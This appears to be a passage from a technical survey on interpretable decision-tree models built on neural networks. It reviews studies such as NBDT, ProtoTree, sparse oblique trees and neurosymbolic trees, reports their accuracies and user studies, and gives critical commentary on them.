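Each case has ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and the answer is yes or no. The trees are one to four levels deep and use one to four of the fields. A third of the models learned only to answer. Another third also learned to give the true reason, for example "yes, because oversight is low and risk is over 70". The rest learned to give a false reason, taken from a second tree that shares no fields with the real one.

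Zhong and colleagues then showed a stronger language model ten of a model's answers and asked it to work out the rule. In most conditions it also received the output of a tool that examines the model's internals. Another language model applied the proposed rule to the 90 remaining cases. The table shows how often its predictions matched the trained model's answers:

| Evidence besides the ten answers | No reasons taught | True reasons | False reasons |
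|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Simple gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

True stated reasons were the most useful evidence, but false ones were slightly worse than having none. Relevance patching and simple gradients, which estimate how strongly each field affects the answer, helped in all three conditions. Circuit tracing, which is meant to map the model's internal computation, gave no reliable benefit, and neither did several other tools.

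Predictions got worse as the trees got deeper. Among models that had learned no reasons, relevance patching led to 96.6% correct predictions for trees of depth 1 but only 60.8% for depth 4. Compared with using the ten answers alone, it improved accuracy by 2.2 percentage points at depth 1, about 6.5 points at depths 2 and 3, and 3.6 points at depth 4. Relevance patching helped more with identifying the right fields. At depth 4, proposed rules scored 56.7% with it and 34.0% without it on a measure that combines how many of the true fields a rule includes and how many of its fields are true. But a tree of depth 4 has 15 tests, and knowing which four fields they use isn't enough to determine the thresholds or how the tests fit together.

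A method with no access to the model's internals did nearly as well. It generated many decision trees consistent with the ten answers and took a majority vote, which gave 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. This resembles TREPAN, but with ten random queries where TREPAN would use thousands. The voting method benefited from assuming, correctly, that the hidden rule was a tree. Auditors of ordinary networks can't assume that, and Zhong and colleagues don't claim that even their own models store the rules internally as trees.

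## Image classifiers built as trees with named nodes or example patches

Zhong and colleagues' hidden trees tested named fields such as horsepower. Photographs have no such fields, so a tree that classifies them needs learned tests. Few of the learned tests in Frosst and Hinton's soft tree had names. Later designers tried to make learned tests readable by naming them after groups of classes, illustrating them with patches of training photographs, or limiting how many neural features each test uses.

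### Neural-backed decision trees

Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, turn the last layer of an ordinary image network into a tree. That layer holds one list of weights for each class. To score a class, the network multiplies the image's features by the class's weights and adds up the results. Wan and colleagues build the tree from these weights:

1. Make a leaf for each class and give it that class's weights.
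2. Join the two leaves or groups with the most similar weights under a new node, and repeat until a single root remains.
3. Give each inner node the average of the weights of all the leaves below it.
4. Look up those leaves in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by kind, and name the node after the narrowest term that covers them all. A node above "dog" and "cat" becomes "mammal".

The names are added last and play no part in the computation. Because of the averaging in step 3, a node's score is the average of the ordinary scores of the classes below it. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, so a node named "animal or vehicle" compares the average of six scores with the average of four. Suppose "cat" scores 9, the other animals score 0 and every vehicle scores 2. The animals average 1.5 and the vehicles average 2, so the node favours "vehicle"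 although "cat" has by far the highest score.

To prevent such errors, Wan and colleagues retrain the network with an extra penalty when the tree gives the correct class a low probability. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a tree made from a mid-sized network was right 61.9% of the time without the penalty and 77.1% with it. The original network scored 75.9%.

The tree converts the scores at each node into branch probabilities, multiplies them along each path, and outputs the class with the highest product. It can therefore recover from an uncertain mistake near the root, but, as in Frosst and Hinton's soft tree, the path to the winning class may begin with the less probable branch. Wan and colleagues also tried hard routing, which always takes the more probable branch. The table gives accuracies for a larger network:

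| Dataset | Original network | Retrained network, without the tree | Tree, highest product | Tree, hard routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.6% | not reported | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.1% | 82.9% | 83.0% | 82.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 67.7% | 68.5% | 67.7% | 64.4% |

On the much larger ImageNet, the tree scored 76.6% and the original network 77.2%. These losses were small for the time: AIhub's *Making decision trees accurate again* (2020) reports that ordinary decision trees trail neural networks by up to 40% on image datasets. However, the penalty also improves the network when it runs without the tree, so the retrained network is a fairer baseline than the original. Compared with the retrained network, hard routing lowers accuracy by about four points on TinyImageNet.

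The most accurate tree also has nodes that are harder to name than WordNet's. When Wan and colleagues used WordNet's hierarchy for the mid-sized network, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 77.1% to 74.1%. WordNet groups birds with cats because both are animals, but birds look more like planes, since photographs often show both against the sky. A hierarchy built from the network's weights follows such visual similarities, which WordNet may have no word for.

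### Checking the names

Some nodes seem to sort images by shape or setting, such as "cylindrical" or "aquatic", but WordNet lacks terms for these. Wan and colleagues therefore treat each name as a hypothesis. To test "animal or vehicle", they collect pictures of kinds of animals and vehicles that the network never trained on, such as elephants, and measure what share go down the expected branch. If the share is low, they try another name.

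For the root of one CIFAR-10 tree, 80–95% of the new images took the expected branch. Results were weaker for a smaller network tested on classes from TinyImageNet:

| Name of the test | New classes | Images taking the expected branch |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle or craft | 9 | 77.8% |
| Animal or vehicle | 71 | 74.8% |
| Carnivore or ungulate | 19 | 67.8% |
| Placental or vertebrate | 36 | 54.9% |

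Random guessing would give 50%. The last name doesn't describe a choice, because every placental mammal is a vertebrate. "Vertebrate" was the narrowest term that covered a mixed group of classes.

Wan and colleagues emphasize that the original network did 8 to 16 points worse on these tasks. But the tree had an advantage, because each node chose between two branches while the original network had to choose among all ten classes.

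Other images show that a node's name can omit features that affect where the tree sends an image. The tree sent 88% of seashore pictures, which contained no vehicles, to a group that Wan and colleagues describe as vehicles with a blue context, mostly to "ship". Someone who read only "vehicle" on the path would not learn that water can be enough to send an image there. The tree classified 90% of teddy bears as animals. The names also depend on the network's accuracy. A less accurate network produced a tree that grouped frogs and cats with airplanes.

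*HCL-FF* (2026) reuses the clustering of weights to group classes for training another kind of network, which doesn't require anyone to read the nodes. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) still aims for readability and gives each node a small set of named concepts. To check whether information leaks through the concepts regardless of their names, it measures how much more accurate the model is with these concepts than with the same number of random ones.

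### Whether the named paths helped people

Wan and colleagues call a model interpretable if a person can tell when it has made a sizable mistake, a definition they take from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. They ran three online surveys comparing the tree's paths with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a prediction.

In the first survey, people saw three images and had to find the one the model had misclassified. They saw the path with its probabilities, such as "animal (90%), mammal (95%)", but not the final class. They found the mistake in 237 of 600 responses, compared with 87 of 600 for saliency maps, which Wan and colleagues describe as nearly three times better. Guessing would find about 200, so the paths helped only a little, and the saliency maps seem to have misled people. The task was also partly impossible, because about 37% of the tree's errors happen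 at the last step, which the survey hid.

The second survey used photographs so blurred that people classified only 27.2% of them correctly without help. They then saw two conflicting predictions, one from the tree with its path and one from the original network with a saliency map. Each model was right on 30% of the images, and both were wrong on the rest. People agreed with the tree in 52% of responses and with the network in 28%. Wan and colleagues count this as an improvement in trust, but the tree's accuracy didn't justify the extra trust, since both models were right equally often.

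In the third survey, both models gave the same prediction and people chose which explanation they trusted more. Of the 374 who chose one, 65.9% preferred the path. When the prediction was wrong, 73.5% did. Under the definition Wan and colleagues adopted, this counts against the paths, because people found them more persuasive when they should have been suspicious.

The probabilities may be more useful for auditing a dataset. If the tree is confident at every node except one, the image may fit two classes. Wan and colleagues ranked ImageNet photographs by how much the tree's certainty varied along the path. About half of the top-ranked examples they show were ambiguous, for instance because they contained two objects and the label could have referred to either.

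### ProtoTree and its example patches

Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, use example patches instead of named nodes. Each inner node of their model, ProtoTree, holds a prototype, which the reader sees as a small patch of a training photograph, and tests whether something similar appears anywhere in the new image. For example, one path identifies a bird as a scarlet tanager if it has a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye.

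A neural network first converts the image into a grid of 7 × 7 positions and describes each position with a list of numbers, 256 of them in the bird model. The prototype is a list of the same length. ProtoTree finds the position whose list is closest to the prototype's and computes

$$p = e^{-d}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two lists and $p$ is the probability of taking the "present" branch. A perfect match gives 1, a distance of 0.1 gives 0.90 and a distance of 2 gives 0.14. The probability drops below one half at a distance of about 0.69.

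During training, the prototypes can take any values, so they don't correspond to real patches. Afterwards, Nauta and colleagues replace each prototype with the nearest patch from the training images. These patches were so close to the prototypes that replacing them barely changed the accuracy.

Nauta and colleagues also prune the tree. A bird tree of height 9 starts with 511 prototypes and 512 leaves, but many leaves end up giving all 200 species almost the same probability. Pruning removes every leaf whose highest class probability is at most 0.01, twice the value for a uniform guess, along with any tests that are then unnecessary. This eliminates about 60% of the bird prototypes and 90% of the car prototypes, again with almost no effect on accuracy.

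| Model | Accuracy, 200 bird species | Prototypes | Accuracy, 196 car types | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 2,000 | 86.1% | 1,960 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 202 | 86.6% | 195 |
| Five ProtoTrees averaged | 87.2% | 1,008 | 91.5% | 977 |
| Best opaque model compared | 87.5% | none | 93.8% | none |

The earlier model ProtoPNet, from *This Looks Like That* (2018), adds up weighted similarities to all its prototypes and has no tree. The comparison on birds is not quite even, because ProtoTree used a larger network already trained on photographs of plants and animals. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues retrained ProtoTree with its default settings in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), and it reached 83.1% on birds but only 83.2% on cars.

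ProtoTree uses soft routing during training, but a single path through the trained tree rarely leads to a different answer from the full tree. On test images of birds, the most likely leaf alone gave the same prediction as the full weighted sum over leaves 99.9% of the time, and taking the more probable branch at every node gave the same prediction 98.7% of the time. A reader can therefore follow one path, which has 8.3 tests on average and at most nine.

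Nauta and colleagues call the result fully simulatable. A reader can simulate the routing if given the answers to the tests, but working out an answer requires running the network and measuring a distance between lists of 256 numbers. In practice, people have to look at two patches and hope that their impression of similarity agrees with the computed distance. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that the two can differ, and that it isn't always clear why a patch is scored as similar. They also found that prototypes near the root tend to be less meaningful, probably because one patch has to split many species into two groups.

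### What the patches leave out

Some of the patches show background. One node separates gray catbirds from black terns by the presence of a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs usually appear against sky or water. Nauta and colleagues argue that the tree usefully exposes this bias.

However, the patch may not show what the network used. ProtoTree draws a rectangle around the grid position with the best match, but a network's description of one position can depend on a much larger area or the whole image. In one example from *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023), the rectangles suggest that the model is comparing tree branches, although the bird also affects the comparison. Xu-Darme and colleagues tested several methods of locating the important pixels. They deleted the pixels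 each method picked, up to 2% of the image, and measured how much the similarity changed. Two established saliency methods found influential pixels better than ProtoTree's rectangles did, and their pixels were more often on the bird.

When a patch shows a leaf, an auditor can't tell from the tree alone whether the model learned to use leaves or the patch's rectangle is in the wrong place.

### A reader study with ProtoTree

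*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations like these help people recognise correct predictions, in 19 online studies with 50 participants each. For ProtoTree and three other methods, the studies used images of birds with the species names hidden, so that people had to rely on the explanations.

In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they had to choose the correct answer from four options. Pilot participants found ProtoTree's 511-node tree overwhelming, so Kim and colleagues simplified it. People saw the model's decisions up to the last two tests, then judged for themselves whether each of the two remaining prototypes was present. Their answers led to one of four species.

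| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right option chosen from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM (saliency map) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet (map of evidence from small regions) | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed ProtoTree's wrong predictions almost as often as its correct ones. The last column covers only images that the model classified correctly, and guessing would give 25%. Anyone who answered ProtoTree's last two tests as the model did would have been right every time. If both tests were equally hard and people's errors were independent, a score of 33.8% would mean that people agreed with the model on about 58% of the tests, compared with 50% from guessing.

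Participants in the same study had difficulty with the learned tests rather than the tree format. In a warm-up with a simple decision tree, they judged its predictions correctly 86.5% of the time. When they rated how similar the patches looked, their ratings had a correlation of just 0.06 with the model's similarity scores. In another version, Kim and colleagues asked people to point out the first step they disagreed with, but accuracy on the agreement task stayed near 50%.

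Kim and colleagues note that their samples were small and that an ideal study would involve experts or the system's actual users. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that fine-grained ratings are unreliable and that the rectangles mislead people. The objection about ratings weakens the 0.06 correlation but doesn't affect the choice among four options. Misleading rectangles plausibly explain the poor results, but they are part of ProtoTree's explanation, so a user would be misled too.

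In their own experiments, Davoodi and colleagues outlined the strongly matching area more precisely and asked people to choose the better of two prototypes. *DisParQ* (2026) describes a study closer to the test at a ProtoTree node: 120 people were shown a prototype and had to pick the matching part from four marked regions of a new image.

### Similar to the network but not to a person

*This Looks Like That* reports that the patches nearest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) show in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that a patch close to a prototype can look unlike it, and that a patch that looks like the prototype can be far from it. They tested ProtoPNet rather than ProtoTree, but both models measure similarity as a distance between network features.

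In their first experiment, they added noise too faint for people to see, chosen to make a prototype of a bird's head match the bird's stomach. The classifications stayed correct, but the explanations became absurd. For a ProtoPNet based on one network, they could move at least one of the five best-matching prototypes to an arbitrary place in 99.5% of 200 test images. Training on deliberately altered images reduced this rate to 34.0%, but accuracy on normal images fell from 75.8% to 56.3%.

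That experiment requires an attacker, but the problem in the second could arise by accident, for example if a hospital collected its images from several sources. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training images of 100 of the 200 bird species, leaving traces that people barely notice. Three ProtoPNets scored 80–82% when the test images had the same pattern of compression, but only 45–50% on the uncompressed originals.

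The models had learned to use the compression traces, but their explanations still showed ordinary bird parts, so a person would have found the patches convincing and missed the basis of the decision. Compressing random training images from all species largely restored the accuracy and made the similarity scores steadier, but it did not completely remove the problem.

This limits a repair that Nauta and colleagues suggest, in which a person replaces unwanted prototypes by hand. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes a user study of a similar repair. The researchers added distracting patches to bird photographs, trained a ProtoPNet and asked people to remove the prototypes that depended on the patches. The researchers had identified 27 clear cases among 1,509 prototypes by eye. A person can find such prototypes because the added patches are visible, but visual inspection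 would not reveal a prototype that depends on compression traces.

### Sparse tests over neural features

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025), in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, keep the early layers of an image network, which turn pixels into features, and replace the later layers with a hard-routed tree. They train the tree to reproduce the original network's outputs. Each test has the form

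$$w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_{400} z_{400} + b \ge 0$$

where the $z$ values are the 400 features and the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are learned. Such a tree is called oblique because its tests can cut diagonally through the data, which avoids the staircase that Sheh and Monteath described. It is sparse if most of the weights are zero. A test with only two non-zero weights might be "0.6 times feature 12, minus 0.4 times feature 87, is at least 0.1".

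The training method improves one node at a time while holding the others fixed, working from the deepest nodes up to the root. It minimises

$$\text{total error} + \lambda \sum_i N_i^{\alpha}\,\lVert w_i\rVert_1$$

where $N_i$ is the number of training images that reach node $i$ and $\lVert w_i\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. A larger $\lambda$ pushes more weights to zero. If all of a node's weights reach zero, it sends every image the same way, so the program removes it.

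The exponent $\alpha$ controls where in the tree the zeros occur. At a node that handles $N_i$ images, the penalty per image has strength $\lambda N_i^{\alpha-1}$. With $\alpha = 0$, a node that handles 6,000 images has ten times the penalty per image of a root that handles 60,000, so the root keeps more features. With $\alpha = 1$, the penalty per image is the same at every node, and with $\alpha > 1$ it is strongest at the root.

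Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of ten kinds of clothing, shoes and bags. Their best tree has 11 tests and 12 leaves and misclassifies 11.7% of the test images, about one percentage point more than the network. It has 1,298 non-zero parameters, compared with 59,134 in the layers it replaces. A standard CART tree, which tests a single feature at each node, had 5,567 nodes and misclassified 23.4% of the images using the same 400 features.

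The small tree is easy to draw, but each of its tests uses between 32 and 219 features. An image that reaches the "sneaker" leaf goes through four tests with a total of 445 weighted features, which the network has to compute first. The researchers report that other settings reduce the whole tree to about 220 non-zero parameters with broadly similar error, but that would still leave around 20 features per test.

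To interpret each test, the researchers first look at which classes it separates. The root sends most shoes and bags one way and most tops, coats and trousers the other. They then work out which part of the image can affect each feature and combine these areas into a map, giving more influence to features with larger weights. For the test that separates sneakers from bags, the map is strongest at the upper left, where a bag has a corner and a shoe has empty space. For the test that separates trousers from T-shirts, the map highlights the gap between the legs.

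They checked the first of these interpretations by editing an image. Both the tree and the original network had mistaken an oddly shaped bag for a sneaker. After the researchers drew in the missing corner, both classified it as a bag. The edit had the predicted effect, which is better evidence than a plausible-looking map, but it is only one image.

They also switched off every feature that a given test doesn't use and ran the original network on the rest. The network could then recognise only certain classes, which suggests that it also relies on the features the tree selects. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) reports a similar result for 16 ImageNet classes, where a 20-leaf tree didn't use 83% of the features and the network performed almost as well without them.

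A map of this kind shows which parts of an image a test uses, but not what pattern it responds to there. The location is enough when the test uses a bag's corner, which people can recognise and describe. But the test that separates coats from shirts combines 193 features, and readers can't learn from a map of their locations what makes something a coat.

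## Neurosymbolic decision trees that learn card-game rules

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán had to work out what their tests meant after training. In *Neurosymbolic Decision Trees*, Möller, Norlander and colleagues (2025) instead decide beforehand which tests a tree may use, and write down in logic how the result of a complicated test follows from simpler ones. "Neurosymbolic" describes systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán also use the word for their image trees, but their tests are weighted sums of features. In Möller, Norlander and colleagues' trees, each test is a logical statement, and a neural network may help decide whether it is true.

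### TILDE and questions about objects

The logical side comes from TILDE, which Blockeel and De Raedt introduced in 1998. Most other tree-building programs need a fixed list of attributes for every case, which is awkward for a picture that may contain two shapes or ten, or for a molecule with any number of atoms. TILDE takes each case as a set of facts, and its tests can check whether some object exists and how it relates to other objects.

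Blockeel, De Raedt and colleagues (2000), in *Scaling Up Inductive Logic Programming by Learning From Interpretations*, illustrate this with drawings of circles, squares and triangles that fall into two classes. The tree has two tests. The root asks whether there is a triangle X, and the "yes" branch then asks whether X is inside some object Y. A drawing that passes both is positive. TILDE can also print the tree as rules, to be tried in order:

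1. If a triangle is inside another object, the drawing is positive.
2. Otherwise, if there is a triangle, it is negative.
3. Otherwise, it is negative.

At the second node, TILDE checks whether any triangle in the drawing satisfies both conditions together. If one triangle stands alone and another is inside a circle, the answer is "yes", but a reader who picks the first triangle as X at the root will wrongly answer "no". A "no" at the second node means that no triangle in the drawing is inside anything. A test below the "no" branch of the root can't mention X, because there is no triangle for it to refer to.

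The user specifies which tests TILDE can use. At the root in this example, it can test only for a triangle, a square or a circle. Once it has found a shape X, it has ten candidate tests, including whether X points up and whether something is inside X. The user can also define new terms for the tree to use as tests, such as "polygon" for anything that is a triangle or a square. So the user does some of the work that chess experts did for Shapiro.

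Because TILDE chooses one test at a time, it can miss conditions that are only useful together. If a drawing is already known to contain a triangle, testing for a triangle brings no information gain, so TILDE would never reach the test for a triangle that points up. The user has to tell it to try the two conditions together, which Blockeel and colleagues call lookahead.

### Four kinds of test

All of TILDE's tests are symbolic. Möller and colleagues keep these and add three kinds whose answers can be uncertain:

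| Kind of test | What determines the answer | Illustration from a card game |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Recorded data | It is the second turn |
| Probabilistic fact | A probability attached to the statement | The dealer makes a mistake, with probability 0.05 |
| Neural fact | The output of a neural network | This picture shows a face card |
| Neural rule | A logical definition applied to network outputs | The first card has a smaller rank than the second |

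The difference between a neural fact and a neural rule matters most for legibility. For the last test in the table, a network can estimate each card's rank separately, and the rule then compares the two ranks using a written definition of "smaller" that anyone can read. Suppose the network gives the first card an 80% chance of being a five and a 20% chance of being a six, and gives the second card 30% and 70%. The first card is smaller only if it is a five and the second is a six, so the probability of a "yes" is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

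A tree with such tests is equivalent to a probabilistic logic program, in which statements and rules carry probabilities. Each path becomes a rule whose conditions are the tests on the path, with "not" in front of each test that was answered "no". If each leaf holds one class and the answers are independent of one another, the probability of class $c$ for a case $x$ is

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{\text{leaves with class } c}\ \ \prod_{\text{tests on the path}} P(\text{answer} \mid x)$$

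In Möller and colleagues' burglary example, the answers leading to one leaf have probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9. The probability of reaching that leaf is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027, and the other leaves share the remaining 0.973. Because this routing is soft, as in Frosst and Hinton's trees, the most likely path can lead to a different class from the weighted sum of the leaves' predictions.

Multiplying the probabilities of two tests can give the wrong answer when the tests depend on the same thing. Suppose a network gives a card a 60% chance of being a face card, including a 30% chance of being a king. Multiplying the two gives 18% for "face card and king", but the correct probability is 30%, since every king is a face card. Programs for probabilistic logic avoid this error by first converting the formula into a form in which multiplied parts share no variables, so a reader who multiplies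 the printed probabilities by hand may get a different answer from the program. *Propositional Theory Revision through Neural Concept Invention* (Bocklandt, Derkinderen and colleagues, 2026) describes the conversion in detail.

### How NeuID3 builds the tree

The learning algorithm, NeuID3, follows the same plan as ID3 but has to train tests as well as choose them:

1. List the candidate tests that the background knowledge allows at the current node.
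2. Train every candidate that contains a neural network.
3. Score each candidate by its information gain, using probabilities in place of counts.
4. Put the best candidate in the node.
5. Filter the examples for each of the two branches.
6. Repeat the process at the new nodes.

The gain is higher for tests that are confident as well as correct. For example, a node with two positive and two negative examples has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose a candidate test gives each positive example a 0.9 probability of "yes" and each negative example 0.2. The "yes" branch then receives 1.8 positive and 0.4 negative examples, and the "no" branch receives 0.2 and 1.6. The entropies of the branches are about 0.68 and 0.50, so the gain is roughly 0.40 bits. A test that gave the same answers with certainty would have a gain of 1 bit.

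Step 2 needs some care, because the examples at a node are often lopsided. If 90 of 100 examples are negative, a network can achieve a low error by nearly always answering "no". Such a test sends everything down one branch and has almost no information gain. Möller and colleagues therefore multiply each example's contribution to the training loss by

$$\frac{P(\text{node reached} \mid \text{example})}{2 \times \text{share of the example's class at the node}}$$

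If ten positive and 90 negative examples are all certain to reach the node, each positive example gets a weight of 1/(2 × 0.1) = 5 and each negative one gets 1/(2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.56. Both classes then have a total weight of 50, so always answering "no" is no better than guessing. The numerator is the example's probability of reaching the node, so examples that probably went elsewhere in the tree count for less. A positive example with a 40% chance would have a weight of 0.4/(2 × 0.1) = 2.

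This procedure trains a test to separate the classes at its node, but doesn't directly train it to detect what its name describes. If a network receives the whole case as input, the easiest way to separate the classes at the root may be to learn the complete rule, which would make the rest of the tree unnecessary. A neural rule restricts this because its definition limits what the network can contribute. Having a written definition does not in itself increase a test's information gain.

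Training every candidate also takes a lot of computation. A tree with seven inner nodes and ten neural candidates at each would require 70 training runs, 63 of which produce tests that the tree doesn't use. ID3 also scores tests that it then rejects, but scoring a symbolic test only takes counting.

### Data tables with pictures of digits

In one set of experiments, Möller and colleagues replaced entries in ordinary data tables with images of digits, so a system had to interpret the images as well as find the rule that connects the entries to the class. This change lowered the neurosymbolic tree's accuracy by about 0.02 and a plain neural network's by about 0.40.

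The car evaluation data were harder for the tree, whose accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.74. This may be because classifying these cars takes many tests. The trees that Izza and colleagues trained on car evaluation data had 22 and 29 paths. A tree that reads each digit correctly 98% of the time reads six digits without error only about 89% of the time.

The contrast with the plain network is good evidence that logical structure helps a system learn from images when the hidden rule is a combination of discrete values. These tables meet that condition because each picture stands for one symbol. A photograph of a coat has no such symbol, so the result is little evidence about the clothing images in the previous section.

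### Learning the rules of Eleusis

In the card game Eleusis, one player invents a secret rule about which cards may follow which, and the others try to discover it from the plays that are accepted or rejected. Möller and colleagues make this induction problem neurosymbolic by using pictures of cards, so NeuID3 has to learn to recognise relevant properties of the cards while it looks for the rule.

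They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true positives that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The score depends on which class counts as positive. If 20 of 100 plays are legal, and a model accepts 15 of the legal plays and five illegal ones, its F1 score is 0.75 for legal plays but 0.94 for illegal ones.

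The experiments used four sets of background knowledge, which determine the tests NeuID3 can choose from. Tests trained for one tree can also go into the background knowledge for another. In the reuse experiment, this raised the F1 score from 0.863 to 0.981. A trained test can therefore work as a component, much like Shapiro's named sub-problems. However, the class these figures refer to isn't given in the table, and 0.863 is close to the scores Möller and colleagues report elsewhere for the negative class. The gain for the other class could be larger or smaller.

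The paper is also inconsistent about one rule, hidden_order_simple, which makes it hard to compare a learned tree with the rule it was supposed to find. The text describes the rule as a disjunction, meaning that one of its conditions is enough, but the figure and the table that print it join the conditions with "and". The English manual for Shapiro's chess trees had the same kind of mistake.

### What a reader gets from the tree

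Möller and colleagues call the learned structures human-readable. Two tests from the card experiments show how much that depends on the background knowledge.

The root of a tree might use a neural rule to test whether one card has a smaller rank than another. A person can read the comparison and see that the network is meant to identify ranks. An auditor can check this by showing the network each card and counting how often it gets the rank right. For a standard deck, the auditor would need to show it 52 different cards, perhaps with several pictures of each.

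If a bare neural fact called rel_rank replaced this test, the tree would look just as short, and the name would suggest the relative rank of two cards. But the test's answer would be the network's output, and no definition would connect that output to rank. The network might also respond to suit or colour if that helped separate legal plays from illegal ones. Checking the test directly would mean looking at up to 52 × 52 = 2,704 ordered pairs of cards. If the answers didn't match the name, the auditor would still have to work out what the network detects.

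The two trees are equally easy to follow once someone supplies the answers to their tests, but they differ in how much the reader knows about each test.

The paper includes no study with readers, so "human-readable" is the researchers' own description. It also gives no accuracy for individual predicates, the named properties and relations that the tree's tests use. A high F1 score for the whole tree doesn't show that each predicate is accurate. Measuring the predicates' accuracy would have been fairly easy for cards, whose true ranks and suits are known. Möller and colleagues also don't print a complete tree that NeuID3 learned for the card game, so readers can't judge how readable it is.

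### Adding unnamed tests to an existing tree

Later work has varied which parts a person supplies and which a program learns. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (2026) takes a robot's safety rules as given and learns only their predicates. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a language model translate a written description into logical constraints rather than learning them from examples.

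NeTheR, a program by Bocklandt and colleagues, repairs a rule or decision tree that is roughly right. It can remove a test, add a symbolic one, or insert what they call a neural concept, which is a learned test with no meaning specified in advance.

In the running example, the task is to find photographs by Alice or Bob that show a bird or a fish. An expert's rule requires one of the two photographers and an animal with hollow bones or gills. The rule misses penguins, whose bones aren't hollow. A neural concept that takes the picture as input could be added as a third alternative to bones and gills, and might learn to recognise wings.

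NeTheR avoids NeuID3's heavy computation by estimating what a new network could achieve before training it. It finds the cases whose classification would change if the relevant part of the rule were always true, or always false. These are the only cases that a new test there can affect. In a worked example with ten photographs, the original rule has an F1 score of 0.55, and a neural concept added beside "hollow bones or gills" could affect four of them. The score would rise to 0.86 if all four were classified correctly and fall to 0.50 if all four were classified wrongly. The best purely symbolic change gives 0.77.

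Whether the network is worth trying depends on how well networks usually do. If the estimate is halfway between the two extremes, the expected score is 0.68, and NeTheR makes the symbolic change. If the estimate is 80% of the way to the best case, the expected score is 0.79, and NeTheR trains the network. It also accounts for uncertainty with a ratio that investors use to compare risky assets, and updates its estimate after each network it trains. The ten photographs include two pairs in which both photographs have the same recorded facts but different classes, so no symbolic test could separate them.

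In the experiments, NeTheR trained an average of 1.5 networks while searching and another 2.2 to set its initial expectation. A full revision took about 22 minutes. In one series, the starting point was a decision tree learned from the data, with a deliberately imperfect F1 score:

| Data | F1 of the starting tree | Average change after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (Pascal VOC) | 0.70 | +0.16 |
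| House listings with photographs | 0.80 | +0.12 |
| Animals | 0.84 | +0.08 |
| Faces | 0.74 | +0.07 |
| Birds | 0.78 | +0.07 |
| Skin lesions | 0.81 | +0.05 |
| Music | 0.78 | −0.03 |
| Artificial time series | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Brightness of stars over time | 0.75 | −0.10 |

The revisions helped on all six image datasets and hurt on the other three. For images, NeTheR could build on a network already trained on other pictures, but it had no such starting point for the other data. On those three datasets, the neural concepts raised the F1 score by an average of 0.12 on the cases used to choose between revisions but lowered it by 0.04 on new cases.

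The classes in these experiments came from randomly generated formulas, so the results measure how well NeTheR recovers rules built into the data. Bocklandt and colleagues also tried it on real melanoma diagnoses. A learned decision tree scored 85.0 and the revised version 86.9, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect ranking.

Bocklandt and colleagues say explicitly that they give up the meaning of individual neural concepts in return for more expressive power. In one bird example, a symbolic test and a neural concept together raised the F1 score from 0.78 to 0.99. A reader can inspect the rule and see where the concept sits in it, but cannot tell from the rule what the concept detects in the photographs. An unnamed concept is at least harder to misread than a label like rel_rank, which readers may interpret in a way that nobody has checked. An auditor could start with the cases the concept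 can affect, which NeTheR already computes. Bocklandt and colleagues suggest using the same cases to train more coherent concepts, but they have not tested whether people can understand the revised rules.

### Naming the tests afterwards

In *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026) also let a program invent its own tests, but then use a language model to name them. Their system, γILP, learns rules about the objects in a picture without object labels. It groups similar objects into clusters and learns which clusters, or pairs of clusters, indicate the class. The predicates in these rules are placeholders until a multimodal language model examines the images in the relevant clusters and describes their common property or relation.

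They tested this on drawings of coloured shapes, with 30 examples for training and 30 for testing. In the best of ten runs, γILP was 100% accurate on two simple patterns, "at least one red object" and "at least one triangle". It reached 75% on a harder pattern, two-pair, in which the objects form two pairs of the same shape, with matching colours in one pair and different colours in the other.

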